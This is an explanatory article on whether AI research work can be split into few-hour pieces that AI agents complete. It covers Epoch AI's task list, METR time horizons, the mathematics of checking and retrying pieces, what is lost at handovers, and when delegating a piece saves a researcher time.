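# Automating parts of AI research: which tasks can be done in pieces of a few hours

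## What does AI research consist of, and what counts as automating part of it?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of making AI systems better or safer, from choosing ideas to carrying out large training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data). AI systems now do part of this work at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they write code, run experiments and watch training runs, mostly under the direction of human researchers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area of R&D the company had measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

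AI systems are more dependable on short tasks than on long ones, and a research project can last months. One argument is that this matters less than it seems, because much of the routine work in a project would fit into separate pieces of a few hours each. Judging that argument requires knowing what the work is and what it would mean for an AI system to take over part of it.

### One project from idea to result

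David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). They described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, running experiments to test it, getting results and then forming a new hypothesis. One task Owen put to them, a good example of a small project, was to replace the attention mechanism of an existing language model with a sparse version, train the altered model a little further and measure its performance.

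A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Attention is the operation that relates each token to every earlier one, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A document of 10,000 tokens contains about 50 million such pairs. In one form of sparse attention, the model relates each token only to the 500 before it, which leaves about 5 million pairs. Researchers hope the model will perform nearly as well this way.

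The researcher first has to choose this idea over others, such as cleaner data or a smaller model, relying mostly on her own judgement of which is worth a month of work. Then she designs the experiment by deciding which pairs to drop, which model to alter, how long to retrain it, and which test scores to compare. She also needs a control, the original model with the same extra training, to separate the effect of sparse attention from the effect of the training.

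Next, she gathers long documents, removes any that overlap with the test, and rewrites the part of the program that computes attention. Then she debugs it. The worst bugs raise no error message. One of Owen's participants described code that ran normally but gave results the participant could see were mathematically wrong.

Once the code works, she reserves chips, divides the computation among them and launches the runs. Somebody has to watch the runs, because a chip can fail, or the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) can shoot up overnight and spoil the days of computing that follow. When the runs finish, she reads the results. If the scores hold on short documents but fall on long ones, the idea may be wrong, the window of 500 tokens may be too narrow, or there may still be a bug in the code. Depending on which explanation she believes, she drops the idea, widens the window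 or goes back to the code, and the cycle starts again. Throughout, she also reads other people's research and reports her own.

From what the participants told Owen, forming hypotheses and planning go quickly, while coding and debugging take most of the time, even for senior people. Yet six of the eight stressed how much planning matters. They disagreed about how long coding takes. One had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, while another estimated that such work takes "hours or days in a multi-month project".

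Eight interviews from 2024 are weak evidence, and the participants' forecasts about automation are now dated. The description of the research cycle has held up better. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use almost the same stages in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. But they say they roughly follow Owen, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

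### From an occupation to a list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. Their standard source in the United States is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 jobs. The entry closest to an AI researcher is O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which lists fifteen tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Others concern budgets, staffing and meetings with vendors. None mentions training a model or running an experiment, though the entry's list of tools includes PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, under database query software.

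That first task would include choosing sparse attention, coding it and watching the run. If an AI system did all of the coding but none of the choosing, a single rating for the task could not show which part had been automated.

In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a finer list in Epoch AI's newsletter post *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. They drew up more than sixty tasks from the literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle, each divided into subcategories. Envisioning's glossary entry on the proposal, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

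The three authors split a task if AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They tried to divide tasks that call for taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people seem to disagree about those. They considered arranging the list by the stages of a model's development, from first training to public use, but decided against it, partly because a task like writing code for experiments would appear in several stages.

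The category Run covers the execution of training runs and the operation of AI systems for the public. What goes in might be a benchmark (a standard test) with its supporting software, and what comes out is a set of final results. Epoch AI divides it into three subcategories:

- Monitoring runs: watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and bringing the run back to a healthy course.
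- Hardware infrastructure operations: keeping large clusters of chips healthy, busy and quick to recover.
- Inference reliability engineering: keeping the service stable and fast for the people who use the finished model.

Monitoring a training run involves tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose the loss in the sparse-attention run suddenly jumps. Ordinary software can detect this with a threshold and an alarm. Finding the cause is harder, because a corrupt batch of data, a failing chip and a mistake in the new attention code could all produce a similar jump. Each cause also needs a different remedy: skipping the batch and resuming from the last saved copy, moving to another machine, or stopping the run and repairing the code. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring large runs as a matter of heuristics and interventions on the fly, and they note that data on how well AI systems help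 with it remain limited.

Denain, Kwon and Ho rated every task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI systems automate it. The last column below illustrates each level with that overnight run.

| Rating | Epoch AI's definition, in brief | Illustration: watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher reads the logs herself |
| 1, marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but changes neither how the work goes nor who does it | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
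| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs, and she checks the summary |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | She tells AI to test whether a bad batch caused the jump, then picks the remedy |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks AI to keep the run healthy; it finds the cause and proposes a restart, which she approves |
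| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | AI watches, diagnoses and restarts; she sees the finished run |

The authors call their ratings quite subjective and suggest that internal benchmarks could improve on them. Epoch AI also labels the newsletter as the view of its writers, not of the organisation. A list of human tasks may also become outdated. Researchers write memos for one another, but AI systems that communicate in other ways might never need to. Future systems might even make progress in ways so unlike present research that the list would miss it. The sixty tasks also don't carry equal weight, so if AI came to lead a third of them, that would not mean it had saved a third of researchers' hours, let alone made research a third faster.

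### Assistance, partial automation and full automation

In the longer *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen draws on labour economics for the point that automation happens to tasks, not whole occupations, so some of a job's tasks can change while others stay the same. "Automating AI research" can therefore mean several things.

With assistance, a person still does the task and AI makes them faster or better at it, as at levels 1 and 2 of the scale. Under partial automation, AI does some research tasks while people do the rest and direct the whole. Full automation means AI does every research task at least as well as the people it replaces, without their direction. The line between assistance and partial automation is blurry, and level 3 falls roughly on it. Full automation is easier to distinguish. If an agent watched every training run at a company without supervision, that task would be at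 level 5, but as long as people chose the experiments and judged the results, the company's research would be only partly automated. For research as a whole to reach level 5, in Mint's account of the scale, AI would have to identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

Forecasters use milestones between these two conditions. AI Futures, a forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with such an AI could still depend on people to decide what the code is for.

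As the human share of the work shrinks, the kind of work people do may also change. Chan and colleagues point out that people could shift towards verifying that the experiments were sound. Tracking only the old tasks would miss this new work.

### Agents, scaffolds and time horizons

Most AI systems that do research tasks are agents. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal (a window for typed commands), with little or no human input between steps. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it these tools, keeps its notes and divides work among copies of it. For the overnight run, a scaffold might start the model every ten minutes, pass it the newest log and let it restart the job. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, which is one reason Chan and colleagues warn against comparing test results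 across set-ups.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model at 16 hours or more. On METR's test tasks, the model should succeed about half the time or better at work that would take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model itself may need far less time. A higher required success rate gives a shorter horizon. Chan and colleagues cite an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes for the most advanced model at the time they wrote.

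Denain, Kwon and Ho doubt that forecasters can learn enough about research from such figures. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model, which a benchmark can include, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. The three want the task list partly so that, when a benchmark score rises, people could look up which parts of the job the improvement covers.

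### Why the question matters to forecasters

AI that improves AI could shorten the time to later systems. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems find software improvements that lead to more capable systems, which then find further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel around the clock, but limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into a company's work could slow the loop. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra argues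 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Human researchers remained in control at Anthropic during the period METR studied, so any acceleration from AI came while research there was only partly automated.

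## Why might research work split into pieces of a few hours?

At first glance, an AI system that can do eight hours of work should be able to do sixteen by completing two eight-hour pieces. By that reasoning, a project of several months is a series of short jobs. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, generalised the idea: at some time horizon T, an orchestrator (a model or program that hands out work) should be able to split a project of any length into pieces of T hours. The reader weakly guessed that most tasks could be split into eight-hour pieces.

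Applied to AI research, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Much of the time in a research project goes on routine work, such as coding an experiment that someone has already chosen, debugging it and watching the run.
2. A researcher can specify this work in writing, in pieces of a few hours, well enough for a worker who has not followed the project.
3. The researcher, or a program, can check a finished piece for much less than it would cost to do the piece.
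4. An AI system with a time horizon of a few hours can do such pieces, and a company can run many copies of it.

If all four are true, a system that could not complete a project alone could still do a large share of the hours of work in it. That share alone would not determine how much sooner the project would finish. People would still choose the project.

An AI system with a 50% time horizon of four hours would get half of its four-hour pieces wrong. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's time-horizon paper, stresses that the horizon is not the length of time for which an AI system can work independently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon also varies by a large factor with the type of task. METR's tests also favour work that is already separate from everything around it. METR (2026) notes that many test tasks, unlike real work,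 are well defined and require no prior knowledge of a codebase. Epoch AI objects that real tasks come bundled together and are hard to separate.

### From time-limited experts to lists of research tasks

Comparing AI systems with people on a time limit is an older idea than METR's measurements. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most experts at most intellectual work when each expert has only time t. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at answering questions about a short text, a one-day AGI at running scientific experiments, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects and making scientific discoveries.

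Ngo's scale ends at a year. Some projects take people far longer, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, but he holds that these "can almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context". This is the decomposition argument on a much larger scale. Dividing a decade of work into years is easier than dividing a month of work into afternoons, because someone with a year has time to learn the project. On Ngo's scale, supervising a large project requires a one-month AGI, so a system that can only do tasks of a few hours would need people to divide the project and judge the results.

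How long a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. A commenter on Ngo's post compared summarising a 10,000-page book with doing original research on a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Each takes a person about a month, but the commenter thought that AI might soon manage the summary and that language models would never manage the lidar research. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected this to happen closer together than people would otherwise think.

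The interviews in which Owen asked about the sparse-attention experiment also give one estimate of how much research time goes on routine work. He showed participants a second sample task for AI agents, fixing a program with a timing fault between operations on a graphics chip. Six of the eight thought that agents able to do such tasks would automate a significant part of AI R&D. Some descriptions of working days implied that these tasks take up about half of all hours, and one participant put the share at 60% of their time.

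Nobody timed this work, and Owen names measuring it as a natural next step. Two participants thought the sample tasks were too easy to matter because their own work consisted of more open-ended problems. The interviews support the premise that engineering takes up much of a researcher's time. But the estimate of half the hours also assumes that this engineering comes in pieces that someone unfamiliar with the project could do, which is harder to establish.

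Daniel Paleka's *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* asks for less. Paleka thinks that research contains a lot of "dark matter" that fits no category of task, along with taste and ideas that nobody knows how to train for. He proposes to leave those to people and to shorten the researcher's feedback loop, the time between having an idea and learning whether it works. His list of tasks worth automating includes:

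- turning instructions, detailed or vague, into code
- running experiments and fixing minor deployment problems
- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic
- finding anomalies in data
- monitoring experiments and raising the alarm when something is off

Paleka gives reasons to expect progress on these tasks in particular. They take up much of a researcher's time, and a company can generate many training examples for each, with a label or a reward for the right answer. If it can't, it can record what its own researchers type and train a model to imitate them.

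His version of the argument holds even if only part of the project can be split into separate tasks, as long as those tasks save the researcher some waiting. But his list also includes learning what a researcher wants by working with them over time, which a worker who leaves after three hours couldn't do.

### A relay of people who each work a few hours

In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt reported, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that agents had completed software engineering (SWE) projects that would take people months to years. He tentatively put the 50% time horizon between a month and several years for software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas.

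A commenter doubted that these projects were as long as they looked. Suppose a team has to rebuild an existing program, and has the original to consult and a large set of tests to pass. A newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves in that case, write the missing part and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. The next newcomer does the same with another test. The project takes a year of labour, yet nobody has to understand more than a few days' worth of it. The commenter expected such a team to make a huge number of mistakes in whatever the tests did not cover, and to write code that was hard to maintain. AI systems seemed to be failing in roughly that way.

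So the commenter proposed asking of any task, "For what T could you solve this task" with an unlimited supply of people who each work on it for only T hours? This suggests another measure of an AI system, its decomposed time horizon, which is the shortest T at which people working in relay, each replaced after T hours, would match the AI. For the projects in Greenblatt's post, the commenter thought T might be a few days or a week.

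Greenblatt broadly agreed but objected to the unlimited supply of people. He had in mind AI systems that cost between 1% and 100% of what a person would charge for the same task, and comparing them with an unlimited number of people would make little sense. In his more precise version, the AI has a 50% chance of matching the relay, and the relay's total labour is capped at about 100 times what the task would normally need. For a job that takes one person 40 hours, a relay of people working four hours each could use up to about 4,000 hours, or 1,000 shifts.

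Greenblatt thought that an AI with a decomposed horizon of about a week could speed up AI R&D a lot, while an ordinary 50% horizon of a week would matter much less. An AI that matches a relay of people who each work for a week can finish anything the relay could, including year-long projects. He was unsure how much a relay could do on the most important tasks. He also pointed out that AI systems, unlike human newcomers, absorb written notes about a complicated project very quickly and may soon become unusually good at writing such notes for one another.

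The commenter replied that splitting up the tasks under discussion might not slow them much, even if each person worked only briefly. If so, AI that can handle only short tasks could have large effects, perhaps even at the task lengths it can handle in 2026, given enough tedious engineering and broader training. The commenter expected such systems to be weak at learning on the job and to need close human involvement for longer.

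### What checking does to the odds

The relay in the software example works because the tests catch mistakes before the next person builds on them. A simple model of failure shows how much this matters. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this model fitted METR's results on 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve.

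Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. When it is constant, success declines exponentially with task length, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. With a half-life of h hours, the chance of completing a task of t hours is 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length squares the chance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

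An agent with a half-life of four hours would succeed 90% of the time on pieces of about 36 minutes, but 99% of the time only on pieces of three and a half minutes. Anyone who uses longer pieces has to check them. The table shows five ways to give this agent eight hours of work.

| Eight hours of work, done as | Calculation | Chance that all of it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one attempt | 0.5² | 25% |
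| Four 2-hour pieces, no checks | 0.707⁴ | 25% |
| One task, perfect check at the end, up to three attempts | 1 − 0.75³ | 58% |
| Four 2-hour pieces, perfect check after each, up to three attempts at each | (1 − 0.293³)⁴ | 90% |
| The same four pieces, but the checks miss 30% of wrong results | 0.882⁴ | 60% |

Splitting the task helps only if the pieces are checked and retried. Short pieces take less work to retry, so on average the fourth arrangement uses about 11 hours of work, measured in human time, while the third uses about 18.

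In the last row, each attempt at a piece has a 70.7% chance of being right, an 8.8% chance of containing an error that nobody notices, and a 20.5% chance of containing an error that is caught and leads to another attempt. Within three attempts, the piece ends up right 88.2% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise the chance of getting the whole task right only from 60% to 63%, because nearly all the remaining failures come from errors that nobody noticed.

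The difference grows with the length of the project. A month of work, or 160 hours, contains 80 two-hour pieces. With perfect checks and up to five attempts at each piece, the chance that every piece is right is 84%. With checks that miss 30% of wrong results, the chance is below one in 10,000, however many attempts the agent gets. For a 50% chance of getting every piece right, the checks could miss only about 2% of wrong results.

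These figures are too pessimistic for many projects because they count every missed error as fatal. Redwood Research attributes the success on large software tasks partly to agents repeatedly testing and improving their work, which lets them repair earlier bad decisions, so most mistakes are not critical. Research offers fewer chances for such repair when the outcome is unknown. One of the people Owen interviewed imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and test it. If the agent reports that it failed, the researcher has to decide whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. The mistake is obvious if the code fails to compile, but not if a subtle bug makes a good method look useless.

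The calculation is optimistic in other ways too. It assumes that the checks take no time and never reject a correct result. It adds no hours for writing instructions, for a newcomer to learn about the project, or for joining the pieces. It also assumes that each new attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, which METR's data give reason to doubt.

### Would a second attempt fare any better?

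An agent that misunderstands a piece once may well misunderstand it again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's repeated runs. In 83% of cases, a model's runs at a given task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

In the extreme case, the four-hour agent would always succeed on 71% of two-hour pieces and always fail on the other 29%. Retrying would not help, so the chance of completing all four pieces would stay at 25% even with perfect checks. But the checks would still show which pieces had failed, and a person could do those, which would take an average of 2.3 of the eight hours. This case therefore weakens the argument for partial automation much less than the claim that agents could do all the work alone, provided that somebody can recognise a failure.

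The assumption of a constant hazard rate is in doubt. Ord had noticed that people did not seem to fit it. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success should have fallen to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the figures may combine strong and weak workers. Zhao reports that in 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis for AI agents too and concluded that their hazard rates decline as a task goes on.

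Zhao replies that curves of success against task length cannot show this. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for some agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. At a length of four hours, the agent succeeds on 6% of the hard tasks and 84% of the easy ones, so nearly all its successes are on easy tasks. The hazard therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the explanations. In the earlier release of METR's data, they are evidence against a constant or falling hazard for five leading models, under assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

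The dispute matters here because whether the hazard rises or falls over time determines whether splitting a task helps or harms, even without checks between pieces. Suppose the eight-hour task still has a 25% chance of success and each two-hour piece starts afresh. If the hazard rises in proportion to the time already worked, as it might if confusion builds up over a long session, all four pieces succeed 71% of the time. If it falls at a rate in the middle of the range that Zhao cites for leading models, all four succeed only 14% of the time, because the agent becomes more reliable as it works and loses that gain at each handover.

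### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a test of decomposition under nearly ideal conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers' system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake.

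MAKER splits the task into the smallest possible steps, and each agent decides only one. Several agents answer the same question, and the system collects answers until one leads by a set number of votes. It does not count answers that show general signs of trouble.

Such voting can greatly reduce errors. Suppose an agent gets one step in a thousand wrong, its mistakes are independent, and all wrong answers to a step agree. Without voting, a run of a million steps would contain about a thousand errors. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in the whole run is about 0.1%.

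The researchers acknowledge that the best method for solving the puzzle is already known and that a short program could carry it out. Each step and the form of its answer are therefore known in advance. An agent needs to know very little about earlier steps, and the agents can agree on a move without anyone checking it against the finished puzzle.

In the sparse-attention project, a researcher could list some pieces in advance, such as removing documents that overlap with the test data. She couldn't list them all, because what comes after the first run depends on how she interprets its results. An agent that could do every possible next piece might still not know which one to do. Having copies of the agent vote would help if they made different mistakes, but not if they all misread the same result.

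## What is lost when a research project is cut into pieces?

Few jobs split as cleanly as MAKER's puzzle. Anson Ho, who helped draw up the list of research tasks, writes for Epoch AI that if a job were split into one-second steps, each step would depend on a lot of context from the others, and it would be hard to tell which step had caused a failure. Ho therefore calls it absurd that an AI system able to do every one-second task could run the whole economy, even though any job could in principle be split that way.

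A four-hour piece leaves far more room for context than a one-second step, but something can still be lost at every handover, in several ways.

### What one worker learns and the next never hears

In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay for Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argues that doing one piece of a project changes how a person does the next. Newman, an engineer who helped build the program that became Google Docs, writes that he gains more than code from working on one part of a large program. He may understand the existing software better or find a handy way to test it. He may also get a slight hint that something is wrong, which means little until twenty more have piled up and he rethinks his whole approach. If an agent does the piece and then loses its memory, only the code is left.

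Suppose the researcher in the sparse-attention project prepares the documents herself and notices that most of the long ones are legal contracts full of repeated clauses. When the scores fall on long documents two weeks later, she has a possible explanation. A worker told only to remove overlaps with the test would have returned a clean data set and never mentioned the contracts.

Ought, a research organisation, tried this kind of handover with people in late 2018. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes the project, Relay, as a short exploration of how people divide up problems when nobody imposes a structure on them. The players worked on Project Euler problems, which are mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

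The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. A player later recalled sometimes needing all of their ten minutes to read the problem and the record of what others had tried. Players made progress more easily when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the whole problem.

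Relay is weak evidence about what practised teams could do. The players were new to working this way, only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. AI agents can also read ten pages in seconds, an advantage the players lacked.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a written history helps an agent take over unfinished work. They interrupted a coding agent partway through software repairs and gave the half-finished code to a second agent. Some successors received only the code, while others also received the first agent's full log or notes based on it. The median successor took 57% to 59% fewer steps with the log than with the code alone, and 20% to 46% fewer with notes. The history had less effect on whether the repair succeeded. When the first agent had left the repair unfinished, successors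 completed 14% to 24% of repairs from the code alone and 24% to 28% with the most useful kind of history. The three models in the main experiment were fairly small, so these rates may not hold for stronger agents.

Those agents knew from the start what they had to repair. In research, a worker often has to pass on something nobody has fully worked out yet. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules were hidden. An agent given a 300-character summary of the rules won nearly every time. Liu compared a single agent, which played eight rounds and remembered everything, with a relay of eight agents, which each played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

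All six models learned less in the relay than as a single agent, with gains from experience that were 19% to 48% smaller. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds.

The loss occurred because each agent wrote its note from only the previous note and a single round. Replacing the agent did not cause it, since a new agent given the full record of earlier rounds did about as well as the agent that had played them. When Liu also let the writers read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, in the games where each had lost the most. Telling the writers to list what they had confirmed and ruled out made little difference.

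Liu's explanation is that a rule that takes several rounds to work out exists at first only as scattered observations. A writer who can't see why an observation matters leaves it out, so the next agent can't compare it with its own observations. A relay of one of the strongest models lost almost nothing in games that the model could solve within two rounds.

The games are artificial, and even in them the loss may be avoidable. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which chains of people left one another messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals. For a research project, the result is a reason to keep every log and let whoever writes the next instructions read them all. It also suggests that short notes are safest for routine work, where little is left to discover.

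### What the instructions leave out

Ho asked why AI had not automated the handling of emails he had received. One was about a possible job. An AI system could have written a fluent reply, but it had no information about whether he was interested or when he was free. Another followed up a conversation about a project, which the AI had no record of. Epoch AI considers calendar access easy to provide, but supplying the rest of this context might require people to record their conversations routinely, which would raise privacy problems.

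A researcher who writes instructions for someone else also doesn't know what she has left out. She might specify the model, a 500-token window and the scores to compare, but forget to say that last month's scores came from an older version of the test. A worker who follows her instructions exactly will then compare scores from two different versions of the test and get the wrong answer.

In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR roughly estimates how much time people save by already knowing a project. It took real issues from one of its own codebases, recorded how long the maintainers needed to resolve them, and gave some of them to skilled contractors who had never worked on that code. On the four issues with times for both groups, the maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and the contractors took 69 to 113 minutes. METR reports that the contractors took 5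 to 18 times as long. The smallest ratio comes from an issue where the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

There are only four comparisons, and three of them were jobs that took the maintainer five minutes. The ratio of a newcomer's time to the maintainer's should shrink on longer work. A contractor who needs 75 minutes to learn the code and five to fix it takes 16 times as long as the maintainer, but someone who spends a month learning a project and a month doing the work takes only twice as long. Cutting the work into short pieces loses this advantage if each piece goes to a newcomer. A month of 160 hours divides into 40 four-hour pieces, and 75 minutes of learning for each would add 50 hours.

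Agents may not need the same 75 minutes. The AI models knew the tools, which METR's contractors sometimes didn't, but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. The easiest issue for the maintainers, writing simple comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in all 30 runs. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all from 2024, so the failure is weak evidence about current agents.

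METR also found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. This affects how to read a time horizon, because a piece that takes an outsider four hours may take a member of the research team much less time. It would take 13 to 48 minutes if the ratios of 5 to 18 held at that length, though they probably don't.

Knowledge of the subject also seems to help the person giving instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and the more they knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction. Better instructions could explain this, but experts may also give the agent different kinds of work.

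### Finding the piece that failed

The longest chain in Ought's experiment had 41 players, and one wrong line of code was still in the program at the end. The program had become so large and complex that players struggled to find the fault in ten minutes.

A research project can fail even if every worker follows the instructions. Suppose one worker prepares data for the extra training of a sparse-attention model and cuts every document off at 8,000 tokens, while another writes a test with documents of 10,000 tokens. Both pieces pass their own checks. The model's scores then fall on the longest documents because its extra training included none of that length, and the researcher may blame the attention code. A low score at the end of a project doesn't show where the error is, as a failed check on a single piece would.

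In 2025, automated methods were poor at identifying which agent and which step caused a multi-agent system to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 such systems and labelled the agent and step responsible. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. The tests included reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since surpassed.

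The researcher can also look for the fault by replacing one new part at a time with an old one she trusts. If the fault appears only when two parts are used together, she may have to try combinations. Three parts, each in an old and a new version, make eight combinations, and each may require another training run.

### A plan that changes as results arrive

Newman compares two software projects that he helped lead. In the first, he and two friends spent about four months building an early version of Writely, which later became Google Docs. He counts the launch as roughly one person-year of work. They dealt with problems as they came up and rarely worried about long-term consequences.

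The second was Scalyr, a company whose product searched huge volumes of computer logs for the causes of faults. Dozens of engineers worked on the product over ten years, for a total of about 100 person-years. Midway through, the company lost its largest customer and had trouble finding new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea, and spent several years rebuilding the system around it. If the founders had cut the whole project into pieces at the start, their workers could have completed every piece and still built the wrong product.

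Scalyr's engineers also had to look for patterns across many faults, so that one change could remove a whole category of them. A worker who sees only one fault can't do this. Second Thoughts concludes from such cases that an AI system able to manage a one-year project would still struggle with much larger ones.

This is one engineer's experience, and Newman uses it to argue about full automation of software engineering, where AI would have to lead the largest projects. He accepts that AI coding tools are already useful but doubts that partial automation will have drastic effects. If people keep control of the plan, as in the argument for partial automation, agents don't need the skills he used to run Scalyr.

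AI research projects may also be smaller. A reader of the essay with experience of language-model research said the average project lasts three to four months and even major ones rarely last more than nine. The reader described a medium-sized project as two or three researchers working for three to six months. That is 6 to 18 person-months, which is much closer in size to Writely than to Scalyr.

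Newman says Writely was manageable partly because its three builders could keep the whole system in their heads. Assuming a work year of 2,000 hours, dividing the project into four-hour pieces would have spread it over 500 workers, who could not have kept all of it in theirs. Research projects also feed into larger efforts. Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, on how teams now coordinate many pieces of work on data and algorithms that must all be combined into a few models a year.

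Managers already divide large projects among many people, so a project can be divided without losing everything of value. But those people usually stay for months. They ask questions when an instruction makes no sense, hear about changes over lunch, and warn the manager when the plan looks wrong.

A researcher who uses agents can keep the overall plan in her head and divide only the next few days of work into pieces. After each run, she decides what the result means and writes new instructions. This keeps the project from following an outdated list of pieces, but the time she spends writing instructions and checking results reduces the time the agents save.

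### When handing over a piece pays

Delegating a piece saves a researcher time if she can specify it, check the result and repair it in less time than she would need to do the piece herself. The time she spends waiting for the result matters less, as long as she has other work to do.

In the simple case where a researcher discards a bad result and does the piece herself, delegating it to an agent takes her *s + c + (1 − p)h* minutes on average, where *s* is the time to write the instructions, *c* the time to check the result, *p* the probability that the agent succeeds and *h* the time she would need alone. Delegation saves her time on average when *s + c* is less than *p × h*.

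The table applies this to two pieces of the sparse-attention project, using invented but plausible times. Each piece would take the researcher four hours, and the agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at each.

| Piece | Alone | Instructions | Check | Average with agent | With an agent that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that overlap with the test | 240 min | 20 min | 25 min | 117 min | 45 min |
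| Find out why scores fall on long documents | 240 min | 60 min | 180 min | 312 min | 240 min |

A researcher can describe the overlap between the data and the test precisely, and check the result by searching the cleaned data for passages from the test, so delegating this task would be worthwhile even if the agent succeeded only one time in five. To delegate the diagnosis, she has to write down the history of the project, and she can't judge the agent's explanation without repeating most of the analysis, so delegating it would save her no work even if the agent never failed.

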